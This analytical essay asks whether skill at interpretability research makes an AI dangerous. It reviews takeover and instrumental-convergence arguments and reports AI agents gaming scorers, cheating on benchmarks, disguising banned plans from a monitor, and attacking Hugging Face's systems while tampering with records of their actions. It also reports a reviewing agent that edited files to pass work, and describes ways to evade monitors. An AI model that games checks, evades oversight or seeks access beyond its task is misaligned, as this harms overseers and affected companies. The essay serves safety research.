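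None of these classifications measures interpretability. OpenAI's tests of "AI self-improvement" come closest. In them, a model diagnoses failed experiments, writes faster code for chips, shortens the training of a small language model and improves another model through further training. An interpretability agent needs some of the same engineering skills, but a model could do well on all of these tests without explaining what a network computes.

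### Which ability comes first?

OpenAI's ratings over a year show its models crossing the thresholds in a definite order.

| Model | Date | Cyber security | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Critical | Below High |
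| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Critical | High |

OpenAI already treated GPT-5.2-Codex as High in biology, so its models received serious ratings first in biology, then in cyber security, and only later in AI research. This order fits the claim that an AI that is good at AI research will already be dangerous, but it depends on where OpenAI set its thresholds, and High may be harder to reach in one category than in another. Models were also doing useful AI research before they reached the threshold for that category. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a model that carried out part of another model's training, and OpenAI rated both models below High in AI research.

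Soares predicted a different sequence in 2023, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He expects AIs to help with capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful, long before they can help with alignment. He argues that a trained network is a tangle of accidents and makeshift tricks, which researchers have to understand before they can change what the system aims at. But that understanding also shows them where the system is inefficient or interferes with itself. He guesses that these flaws are easier to spot than misdirected aims, so interpretability would make AI more powerful before it made AI safer.

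If Soares is right, even an honest interpreter could do harm, because its true findings would help people build more powerful systems that they can't yet control. He presents the order as a guess and gives no example of interpretability greatly improving capabilities. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Capabilities research has clear scores for an AI to train on, while qualities such as honesty are hard to define and measure. Leading models' scores on a well-known programming benchmark rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Lermen mentions interpretability as a part of alignment research that has some benchmarks, so it may be easier to automate than the rest.

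Some pessimists go further and argue that AI could become extremely dangerous before it is useful for safety at all. A model might, for example, be far better than any human at persuasion but still worse than a good human at safety research. Carlsmith instead expects that an AI able to cause a loss of human control could also do alignment research at the level of top human experts. He adds that a rogue AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually, but this point is weakened by the possibility that it could take control first and work on the problem afterwards, perhaps by having human researchers do it. His general expectation is still plausible, because taking over the world seems to need such a wide range of abilities that skill at research would probably be one of them.

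Even if Carlsmith is right that every AI able to take over could also do excellent alignment research, it doesn't follow that every AI able to do such research could take over. The claim that any AI good at interpretability is dangerous depends on that second statement. An unlucky mix of abilities wouldn't establish the claim either, since it would produce dangerous AIs that are bad at research. A single AI that is good at interpretability and not very dangerous would refute it. Such AIs already exist for modest tasks, since GPT-4o mini could test explanations of features. Nobody has yet shown an AI, dangerous or not, that can do open-ended research well.

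### Could someone build a narrow interpreter?

The abilities of general-purpose models vary somewhat independently. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes a model that performs close to Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents in the NeurIPS experiment, but has a "much lower ability to perform cybersecurity tasks" than Anthropic's Opus models. This is encouraging, although Anthropic compared general skills such as coding and tool use and didn't report on interpretability. The difference between the two GPT-6.2 models is less welcome. Sol succeeded in 50.5% of attempts on the browser test, nearly as often as Astra, but didn't reach Astra's rating in AI research. A developer can also strengthen a particular ability on purpose, as OpenAI did in November when it released *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained specially to find security flaws. Adding an ability this way is probably easier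 than leaving out one that grows from ordinary programming.

Blocking dangerous requests limits what users can get out of a model, but it doesn't remove the abilities from the model's weights. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable's filters block a request about hacking or biology, Anthropic has an older model answer it, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes.

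A convincing test would compare two models trained identically, except that developers had removed material on hacking and weapons from one model's data. Researchers would give both models interpretability tasks with known answers, such as Khan and colleagues' 84 circuits, and then an open-ended question for experts to grade. If the filtered model did about as well, the research wouldn't depend on what had been removed. The researchers would then need to try to restore the missing abilities with a little extra training, because a model that regains an ability within a few hours of training was already close to having it. As a warning, Lermen cites an experiment in which Kaunismaa and colleagues trained open models on a frontier model's answers about chemistry. The open models became more capable at dangerous chemistry even though the frontier model had safeguards.

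Biology should be the easiest dangerous ability to leave out of an interpretability agent, since the research hardly uses it. Hacking would be harder to leave out, because an agent that can write and debug its own experiments has already learned a good part of it. Someone could keep the agent weaker at hacking by giving it ready-made tools and accepting less original work. But the agent couldn't do its job without knowing how developers train and test models, so even the narrowest useful agent would be able to mislead people about the models it studies.

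### How dangerous is the ability alone?

The claim is largely true of a self-directed interpreter running on one of the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026. An agent running on GPT-6.2 Astra could break into many real computer systems if it had the tools and access and nothing stopped it. "Dangerous" here means able to do serious damage, and the ratings don't show that any current model could take over the world or cause human extinction. The claim is mostly false of an assistant that tests explanations with a small model and fixed tools.

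Where the claim is true, most of the danger comes from the model's general abilities and very little from its skill at interpretability. Giving the model interpretability work changes its opportunities to do harm more than its abilities, because studying another model's internals requires access to the other model's weights, which are among the most valuable things at an AI lab to steal or tamper with.

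## Does skill at interpretability make bad goals more likely?

An AI with access to another model's weights will steal them or tamper with them only if it has a reason to. If skill at interpretability made such a reason likely, people who call an AI dangerous because it is good at interpretability would be treating its capability as evidence of its disposition, not confusing the two.

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, argue for a link of this kind. They worked at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute but present the views as their own. They write about any AI that can automate large scientific projects, and they think useful alignment research is this hard. Applied to interpretability, the argument has four steps:

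1. Serious interpretability research is hard, in the sense that nobody can lay down the steps in advance and new kinds of obstacle keep appearing.
2. An AI that can do research this hard must pursue outcomes persistently.
3. Current training doesn't reliably determine which outcomes it pursues.
4. Most of the outcomes it might pursue would give it reasons to gain power and resist correction.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out a related argument and assigns a probability to each premise. This is useful because a conclusion can be unlikely even when each premise is likely. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80% chance if the earlier steps hold should give the conclusion only 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

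### Does hard research need persistent goals?

Barnett and Gillen have in mind projects on the scale of curing cancer or building the first atomic bomb. They count an AI as doing such a project if it makes the work about 30 times faster, which means the AI does roughly 97% of the work (1 − 1/30). They accept that an AI can write fairly simple code and be perfectly safe.

The argument for expecting persistence is that nobody can store a solution to every obstacle in advance, so it is much more efficient for an AI to remember the outcome it wants and work out a new route whenever something blocks it. An interpretability agent might discover that its usual tool misses part of what a model computes, then that its best feature is a side effect of the tool, and then that a bug has spoiled a week of results. An agent following a recipe would stop at the first of these. An agent that has overcome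 a hundred such obstacles can probably overcome another, which might be a safeguard.

Barnett and Gillen call a goal "consequentialist" if success depends only on how things turn out. They define this with mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Let *a* be the agent's early actions, *s* the later state of the world, and *g* whether the agent achieved its goal. The goal is consequentialist if

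*I*(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε

where ε is a very small number. Once you know how things turned out, learning what the agent did tells you almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. "The reviewers accept the paper" is a goal like this, since honest data and forged data count equally if the reviewers accept. "Record every experiment" is a constraint on actions, and Barnett and Gillen agree that an AI can have constraints as well. But they expect consequentialist goals to drive most of its problem-solving.

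The NeurIPS experiment gives this some support. Much of the agents' weakness as researchers came from stopping their exploration too early, so making them better researchers may well involve making them more persistent.

Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that safety research needs such powerful AI. They distinguish predicting from steering, and think developers could build a system that weighs evidence far better than people but has little drive to do anything except predict. People could ask it which safety methods would work and then act on the answers themselves. These critics admit that both sides can do little more than compare the task with different episodes from the history of science.

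Interpretability offers slightly better evidence than historical comparison. InterpAgent tests explanations of features by a fixed procedure and does useful work without anything resembling a long-term goal. But its limits also support Barnett and Gillen, because it can't decide what deserves investigation, and an agent that makes those decisions is already steering toward an outcome.

Barnett and Gillen also consider a compromise, an assistant that does four hours of human work at a time. To make research 30 times faster, its supervisor would have to set a new task every eight minutes, which leaves hardly any time to read the results. The assistant would also have to remember what it had learned, because many problems don't divide into four-hour pieces. They conclude that an assistant restricted enough to be safe would no longer be useful. That conclusion depends heavily on their target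 of a thirtyfold speed-up. An assistant that made interpretability research three times faster would leave its supervisor 80 minutes per task, which is enough to check quite a lot.

### Why the goal might be the wrong one

Barnett and Gillen's third step resembles the better-known orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If this is true, an AI clever enough to understand other minds might not be kind to them. But the thesis implies only that bad goals are possible. On its own, it counts against inferring either a good or a bad disposition from a system's capability. Showing that bad goals are *likely* requires looking at how AI systems get their goals.

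Developers currently train AI by giving feedback on its behaviour, and Barnett and Gillen argue that many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training. They imagine a puzzle-solving AI that loses reward whenever it hacks the program that checks its answers. It might come to value honest solutions, or it might wrongly conclude that hacking never works and start hacking when it learns otherwise. Another AI, trained to make money legally, might only want money but have a separate aversion to anything that looks like stealing. It could get around this aversion by paying someone else to steal.

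An AI could also come to value something that was originally only a means. If influence over employees helps it run a factory, training may leave it wanting influence for its own sake. Or it could understand the training process and behave well to avoid being modified, which would be scheming. The feedback might also reward the wrong thing. This is easy to imagine in interpretability, where people may reward an agent for explanations that convince them. The agent could learn to aim at convincing people instead of finding the truth, and the two would look the same for most of its training.

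Only one of these things has to go wrong for the AI to be misaligned. With five independent possible faults, each 20% likely, the chance of at least one would be 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Having many possible faults therefore makes this step more likely, although the argument as a whole becomes less likely with each step it requires.

A goal that is wrong in one of these ways may be only slightly wrong, but Barnett and Gillen argue that some small errors become serious when an AI searches hard for the best outcome by its own standard. For example, a scoring method might rate ordinary explanations accurately but give a few strange ones far too high a score. This does little harm until an AI searches for the highest possible score, which will tend to lead it to the strange explanations.

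None of these faults comes from skill, and a weak agent could have all of them. Skill matters because hard research requires an agent to learn things that weren't in its training. Barnett and Gillen give the example of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to invent Monte Carlo methods, a way of calculating with random samples. An interpretability agent that invents a new way to edit models will have options that nobody rewarded or penalised during training. Skill therefore makes an existing fault more likely to become apparent and do damage, but it is much less clear that skill makes the fault more likely to exist.

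Learning might improve an agent's goals. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe*, Barnett and Gillen see no particular reason for a goal to move closer to the intended one as an AI learns. A commenter on the online version objects that an AI's goal could refer to a concept that the AI refines over time, partly from human feedback. For example, an agent whose goal was to explain models in the way its supervisors would want on reflection would pursue that goal better as it came to understand its supervisors. Such a goal would give a reason to expect improvement, but developers would first have to know how to instil it and how to tell that they had succeeded.

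### From a wrong goal to a dangerous one

An AI with an unintended goal might still be harmless, so the fourth step relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for many of the same means. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, made an early case for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom later named it. Whatever an AI wants, it will usually do better with more resources, and it can't get what it wants if people shut it down or change its goals. Barnett and Gillen add that people want the same resources and can fight back, so a powerful AI would have a strong incentive to disempower them.

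The incentive is stronger when the goal is more ambitious. An agent that wants only a good score on today's task has a reason to get extra computing time, but taking over the world would be a slow and risky way to get that score. Barnett and Gillen answer that people will ask these systems to do very ambitious things, and that an AI's goal will probably have several parts, including some that no limited success would satisfy. This argument is fairly convincing for an AI in charge of a ten-year project, but less so for one that spends a week on a single circuit.

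The four steps make a valid argument, and someone who relies on them isn't confusing capability with disposition. The weakest part is the claim that training will leave an AI with goals that are both ambitious and badly wrong. Skill at interpretability doesn't especially support this claim, since the argument would apply equally to an AI that was as good at designing batteries. Barnett and Gillen think it likely that parts of their paper contain mistakes, perhaps serious enough to change its conclusions, and they say that the AI systems of early 2024 did not seem dangerously capable or goal-directed.

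### Would an agent trained on year-long tasks follow instructions on new ones?

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a 2025 LessWrong essay, challenges the claim about training. It says that an AI takeover is plausible but that Yudkowsky and Soares are far too confident of it. It finds their case strongest when an AI's circumstances change suddenly, as when an AI trained on small, supervised tasks gains control of an army, because nobody can be sure how it would behave then.

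But a research agent might not face such a change. Suppose developers train an agent to follow instructions on research tasks that would take a person a year, then give it other tasks of that length. According to the essay, there is no strong reason to expect the agent to stop following instructions. Models that learn to follow instructions on a narrow set of tasks, such as answering questions in English, also follow them when programming or working in other human languages.

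The essay then suggests using such agents to build better ones. An agent that can handle 12-month tasks would train a successor for 24-month tasks, and so on. Several weaker agents could together grade the stronger one, or they could set it problems whose answers they already knew, such as forecasting events that have already happened. They might also invent new interpretability tools, because an AI may find another AI's internals easier to read than a person would. The essay concedes that research agents might scheme by default, but says they also might not.

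One commenter on the essay objected that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. People can check whether a programming agent has altered its tests, but they have no comparable way to check a claim that some change will make an AI more obedient. The commenter recalled an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because this was easier than holding it and the human graders couldn't tell the difference. An agent that does alignment research for graders who can't judge it might similarly learn to produce arguments that only seem sound.

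Gillen doubts that better supervision would fix this. He thinks methods such as having AIs debate each other might make people 20% more accurate at evaluating research by an AI that is trying to mislead them, and that this is nowhere near enough.

Another commenter argued that an agent able to do a year of good research would probably reason well about almost anything. It could ask itself why it was doing this work, or what it would do with much more power. Its own thinking would then lead it to unfamiliar ideas even if its tasks never changed.

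The objection about supervision is especially serious for interpretability. Developers can train an agent on models whose workings they already know, as with Khan and colleagues' 84 circuits, but they want to use it on models that nobody understands. Barnett and Gillen note that training on solved problems gives even a misaligned AI an incentive to answer unsolved ones correctly, if it can't tell which are which. An agent that knows the field well enough to do original research often could tell. Two year-long tasks may therefore look alike to the developers but differ in whether anyone could catch a dishonest agent, which is what matters most to that agent.

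Skill at interpretability gives an agent an opportunity to mislead people, but not a motive. Training would also have to leave it with a goal that a wrong answer would serve. That goal could be as simple as getting a high score, which gives the agent a motive whenever a wrong answer scores better than a right one.

### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, learned from six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack.

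Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the permitted way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to pass them anyway. The agents realised that this was unethical and outside their task but did it regardless. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

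The incident fits instrumental convergence quite well on a small scale. The agents wanted to pass a test, so they sought access to another company's computers and pooled what they found. At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts the investigators studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. But the main motives that Wijk and colleagues describe concern the test and the other agents taking it, and wanting to pass a test is very different from wanting to disempower humanity.

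Wanting a high score doesn't fully explain what the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information that would help the others, which an agent interested only in its own score wouldn't do. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate with one another in certain cases, and that training may partly explain this behavior. If so, a useful habit from training carried over to a situation where it did harm.

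About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model that the investigators call the "highly-persistent internal model". It pursued its aims for days, whereas the agents in the NeurIPS experiment gave up on ideas within hours. This is some evidence that the persistence that research requires can also lead to serious misconduct, though the two groups differed in many other ways. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run tests on the model themselves, and OpenAI has since deactivated it, as Fortune (2026) reports.

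The incident also counts against one part of the 2025 essay's case. Its author had written in the comments that models that rarely scheme tend to report each other, so they can serve as monitors. At Hugging Face, over 90% of the 533 agents active as the attack grew joined in quickly. Nobody had told them to monitor anyone, so this wasn't a direct test of the claim. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and declined to take part, and readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on LessWrong singled it out for praise.

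The three people investigating the agents' motives had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. A sympathetic analyst would tend to understate deception, so the finding that the agents seldom meant to deceive people is less secure than the finding that they tried to fool the scorer.

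The investigation also didn't cover how training produced this behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants independent investigators to be able to answer both questions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

METR had already examined the conduct of AI agents in a report in May, which treated means, motive and opportunity separately. These correspond roughly to capability, disposition and opportunity. *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-written summary of that report, lists these findings on motive:

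- Cheating was involved in at least 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks.
- Of 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception.
- No company had found clear evidence of long-term power-seeking in the models it had in use.

The summary also describes simple ways to disable or deceive the systems that monitor agents. The agents had motives for cheating and some means of avoiding detection, but they showed no clear sign of the motive that Barnett and Gillen fear most. This is only moderately reassuring, because an AI with a long-term plan would have good reason to hide it.

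If skill made bad goals more likely, conduct should get worse as models improve, other things being equal. OpenAI's recent models show no such simple pattern. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, which is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, is also better at staying within its authorised scope. However, the UK's AI Security Institute found a pre-release version more prone to unrequested attacks in simulation. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

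The models differed in more than skill, because OpenAI changed its training between them. It says, for example, that it improved both the data and the grading for GPT-6 Astra. Conduct seems to depend a good deal on such choices, and a developer can apparently make a model more skilled without predictably changing how well it behaves. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that tests can find some bad dispositions before release. But the fact that a model left its authorised scope doesn't show why it did so. It may have had an aim of its own, or it may have been too eager to finish the task.

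### How chasing a score corrupts research

A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post by one of the investigators, suggests that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their task, and that they hid information and influenced the evaluator because it helped them do so. If this is right, most of them weren't scheming, since they had no deeper goal to conceal from people. They still had a bad disposition and damaged another company.

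An interpretability agent with this disposition could do damage without breaking into anything. InterpAgent scores its explanations on prompts that it writes itself, and the agents in the NeurIPS experiment revised their papers to suit an automated reviewer. An over-eager agent could write easier prompts or learn which phrases get better reviews. It could also test false explanations until one passed by chance. If each false explanation has a 5% chance of passing and the agent tests 20 independently, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will pass. Every number in the agent's report could be accurate, but readers couldn't tell that the other explanations had failed. They could find the failures in a complete log like the one InterpAgent keeps, provided the agent can't edit it.

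Score-chasing and scheming would tend to produce errors in different places. A score-chaser makes errors wherever the scoring is weak, whichever model it is studying, while a schemer might do excellent work for months and falsify only the few findings that matter to its goal. Better scoring, such as rewarding the agent more for discovering its own mistakes than for a tidy result, should therefore help a lot against score-chasing. It may help much less against a schemer, which can accept a lower score on the one occasion when lying is worth it.

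A good record on problems with known answers doesn't show whether an agent is an honest researcher or is only pursuing a high score. When the scorer knows the right answer, telling the truth is the best way to score well, so both kinds of agent will look the same. The difference appears only when the agent studies a model that nobody understands and the scorer has to judge its answers by how plausible they seem.

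A score-chaser normally has no reason to care whether another model is safe, but its developers can give it one by accident. A company eager to release a model will prefer a report that finds no hidden goals. If this preference affects the agent's rewards, the agent may learn to report none. It would then give false reassurance about a possibly dangerous model, without any hostility to people or any plan. The company could reduce the problem by including some models in which its staff had planted hidden goals, and penalising the agent whenever it missed one.

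## When can the agent's findings be used without knowing its goals?

A schemer, or an agent that only wants a high score, can still discover something true about a neural network. If people can confirm the discovery, they may be able to use it without knowing what kind of agent made it. Carlsmith calls this output-focused evaluation, which examines the research itself, as opposed to process-focused evaluation, which examines the system that produced it. In his example, a physicist can check the claims in a string theory textbook, while someone who can't follow the mathematics might look at the reputation of the professors who wrote it and at the peer review.

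Most real judgements of a finding also depend on assumptions about the agent that produced it. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detective is also assuming that Bob couldn't invent such a good story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be very weak evidence. Similarly, in interpretability research, a neat explanation with a dozen supporting examples is less convincing if the agent could have searched through thousands of examples for the dozen that fit. So a check is independent of the agent's goals only if it would still work on an agent that was trying to get a false finding past it.

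### Which interpretability questions have checkable answers?

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, people check whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and predicts new results. In conceptual research, they have no experiment or proof to rely on when they need to judge the work, so they can only think and argue, as philosophers do. Interpretability includes all three kinds.

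| Interpretability task | Kind of research | How people can check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a model's activations from fewer features | A number to improve | Measure the error on new text |
| Explain how Llama-3-8B adds three numbers | Normal science | Change the components and see whether the sums change as predicted |
| Decide what would count as a "goal" inside a network | Conceptual | Argue about it |
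| Judge whether many findings together show that a model is safe | Partly conceptual | Check each finding, then argue about what they add up to |

Carlsmith treats work on circuits as normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating it. Researchers can observe and alter any part of a network and get results at computer speed, whereas neuroscientists have much more limited access to the brain.

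A single project can produce findings that differ in how easily people can test them. People can test the claim that a feature activates when the model lies. It is much harder to test the inference that the model is being honest when the feature is inactive, because the model might be able to lie in some other way. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that safety research is full of such judgements, because researchers can measure only substitutes for the behaviour they care about, such as honesty tests or internal signals, and then have to judge how much these reveal about it.

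### How to check a finding, whoever made it

Suppose an agent reports that one attention head in a language model attends to the previous word. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier words the model draws on as it processes the current one. People could check the report in four steps.

1. **Predict the model's behaviour on new inputs.** Human researchers had described a head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, in just this way. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested the description on 150 new texts and found that the previous word (strictly, the previous token) received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The description was incomplete at best. Its authors were people with no apparent reason to mislead anyone, but the test would have worked equally well on a dishonest agent.

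2. **Intervene on the claimed mechanism.** Attention shows where a component looks, not what effect it has. So researchers replace the component's output with the output it gives for a different text. If a component really carries the identity of the country in "The capital city of Italy is", giving it the value it has for Austria should make "Vienna" more likely. If nothing changes, the component may have no influence on the answer, or it may carry something that the two texts share, and the researchers have to try other pairs.

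3. **Repeat the experiment.** Someone else follows the written method on the full data without seeing the reported numbers. This can reveal faulty code and convenient choices that the report doesn't mention.

4. **Test the method on a model whose mechanism is known**, such as one of Khan and colleagues' 84 circuits. This step says more about a fixed program than about an agent, which may recognise the test.

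Testers should choose the new inputs after the agent has committed to a claim. Suppose a false description would predict the model's response correctly half the time by luck. The chance that it correctly predicts the responses to all 20 independent new inputs is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, whatever the agent's goals are. But passing this test supports the description only for the kinds of input the testers thought to try.

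### Scoring a method by how much it helps

Checking findings one by one is slow, and agents can produce many of them. Some researchers have therefore proposed scoring whole interpretability methods automatically. One agent develops a method for extracting information from a model, and a second agent answers questions about the model's behaviour with and without that information. The questions should take a lot of computation to answer by running the model repeatedly, but be easy to mark. For example, the second agent might have to predict which training examples would improve the model most, or which jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) will still work on new requests.

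The method's score is

score = average over tasks of *R*(*P*₁ − *P*₀, *C*₀ − *C*₁)

Here *P*₁ is how well the second agent does with the method's help, and *P*₀ is how well it does without it. *C*₁ and *C*₀ are the amounts of computing it uses in each case. The reward *R* rises with the improvement in performance and with the reduction in computing. The first agent never sees the tasks used for scoring, so a trick that helps with only one task is worth little. Perhaps 25 tasks would be enough for separate training and test sets.

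The score doesn't depend on human opinion, so an agent can't raise it by writing persuasively. But a method could score highly without helping people understand how the model works. The scheme also needs questions whose answers are easy to confirm, which rules out "does this model have a hidden long-term goal?" Another AI would have to judge which behaviour looked suspicious, and an agent trained for long enough against that judge would learn its biases. A method found through the scheme might still help with some safety problems, such as telling deliberate underperformance from ordinary failure.

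### Why agreement with experts can mislead

It is easier to give an agent a problem that human researchers have already solved and compare the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tried this with its Claude-based agent and six published circuit analyses, each involving 8 to 64 attention heads. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's descriptions of single components and of groups of components matched the experts'. A third measure compared how the agent and the experts had grouped the components. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component analysis, and did reasonably well on all three measures. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its descriptions in one pass did about as well.

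The agent's extra experiments may still have been useful despite this tie. The agent tested its hypotheses on new kinds of sentence, which the simpler system couldn't do, but comparing final answers doesn't measure that. The experts' answers also contained mistakes, so an agent would have lost marks for correctly saying that the head in Pythia-160M was not simply a "previous-token" head.

A more serious problem was that Claude could describe one of the six circuits from memory. This circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the researchers asked about it directly, Claude listed individual components and their roles without running any experiments. During the analysis, it had not mentioned recognising the task. Its answers gave little sign that it had seen the solution before, because they contained errors and most of its explanations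 did not use the original paper's vocabulary.

To test whether Claude was using its experiments at all, the researchers mixed randomly shuffled results into the real ones. Its accuracy fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it wasn't relying only on memory. Below that level the noise made little difference, perhaps because Claude was good at ignoring it or because it filled in the gaps from memory.

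The same work also proposes a test that needs no expert answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change what the model writes. The researchers used the size of the change as the distance between two heads, and then calculated a silhouette score for each way of grouping them:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) ÷ the larger of *a* and *b*

Each head's score compares its average distance from the others in its group with its average distance from the nearest other group. The average score over all heads lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means tighter groups. Across five tasks, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the experts' groupings between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's, on average, between −0.13 and 0.07. On every task, the agent's groupings were better than chance and worse than the experts'. The result of a swap doesn't depend on who proposed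 the grouping or what they had read. But the test can only show that certain heads belong together, so someone still has to check the description of what they do.

### Running the code

By late 2025, agents could already run interpretability experiments, and Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, argued that the bottleneck had become reviewing and trusting their work. Some agents claimed to have removed components to test their importance when their code contained no such experiment. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, a paper that Tan co-wrote, built a reviewing agent called MechEvalAgent that runs the code as well as reading the report. It applies three tests:

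- **Coherence:** do the plan, the code, the results and the conclusions agree with one another?
- **Reproducibility:** does the code run, and does a fresh attempt produce the same results?
- **Generalizability:** does the finding hold for a new model or new data?

Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by agents and 10 by people. More than 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, often for mundane reasons such as a missing software package. Human experts who used the same checklist found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and another 51 that the experts missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checks, but agreement dropped to about 45% when it couldn't run the code.

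Some of the failures were more worrying. One research agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its proposed circuit, although it had measured the performance the circuit preserved at −4.2%. Another reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that its code used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full data was 0.72, so the shortcut made the agent's result look worse and was probably not an attempt to deceive anyone. In another case, though, the same shortcut could just as easily have hidden a bad result.

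The exact counts may be unreliable because the experts were three of the paper's authors and only one reviewed each piece. The reviewing agent wasn't fully reliable either. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was reviewing to justify a pass, until the team restricted its access. Tan admits that nobody yet knows how to evaluate this kind of reviewing agent.

### How far a fixed score can go

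In an Anthropic study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested output-focused evaluation under much more favourable conditions, on research where progress could be scored. They asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery. The study concerns training rather than interpretability, but it shows what developers can do about an agent with unknown goals when they can score its work.

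Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, and a separate program scored the resulting models on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

It then combined these with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* fractions and takes the *n*th root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would get an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by doing well on the easy benchmarks and ignoring a hard one. The program also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

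The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know that each failure had another, hidden benchmark. The top-scoring method beat the original model on all ten hidden benchmarks. When agents worked against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. This is good evidence that researchers can use several varied tests, with one kept hidden, to tell a real improvement from a narrow trick.

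The comparison with human researchers is weaker. The team collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results. The agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of that many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the method is.

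The agents sometimes cheated. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another version of the same paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a monitor that flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result. But the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that it would classify as acceptable.

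These agents also had an honest way to raise their scores. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. Interpretability may contain many questions that current tools can't answer, and nobody can say in advance which ones they are.

### What checking misses

All these checks detect false claims much more reliably than omissions. Suppose an agent studies a model with 100,000 features and reports on 20 of them. People can check all 20, but if the agent also found a feature that makes the model lie and left it out, nothing in the report would direct them to it among the other 99,980.

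Selective reporting is a little easier to catch, because it often leaves traces in the data or code. In one of the 30 pieces that Bai and colleagues examined, an agent reported a neuron's effect of +0.13 as if it were an average over several multilingual tasks, when the figure came from the translation task alone. A human reviewer noticed this, but MechEvalAgent didn't. If the agent had deleted the other results, the reviewer might have missed it too. Chen and colleagues made selective reporting harder by having each agent describe its method in a short paper before it saw any result, and by preventing later changes to that paper. This stops an agent from inventing a new rationale afterwards, though it doesn't reveal an experiment that the agent chose never to propose.

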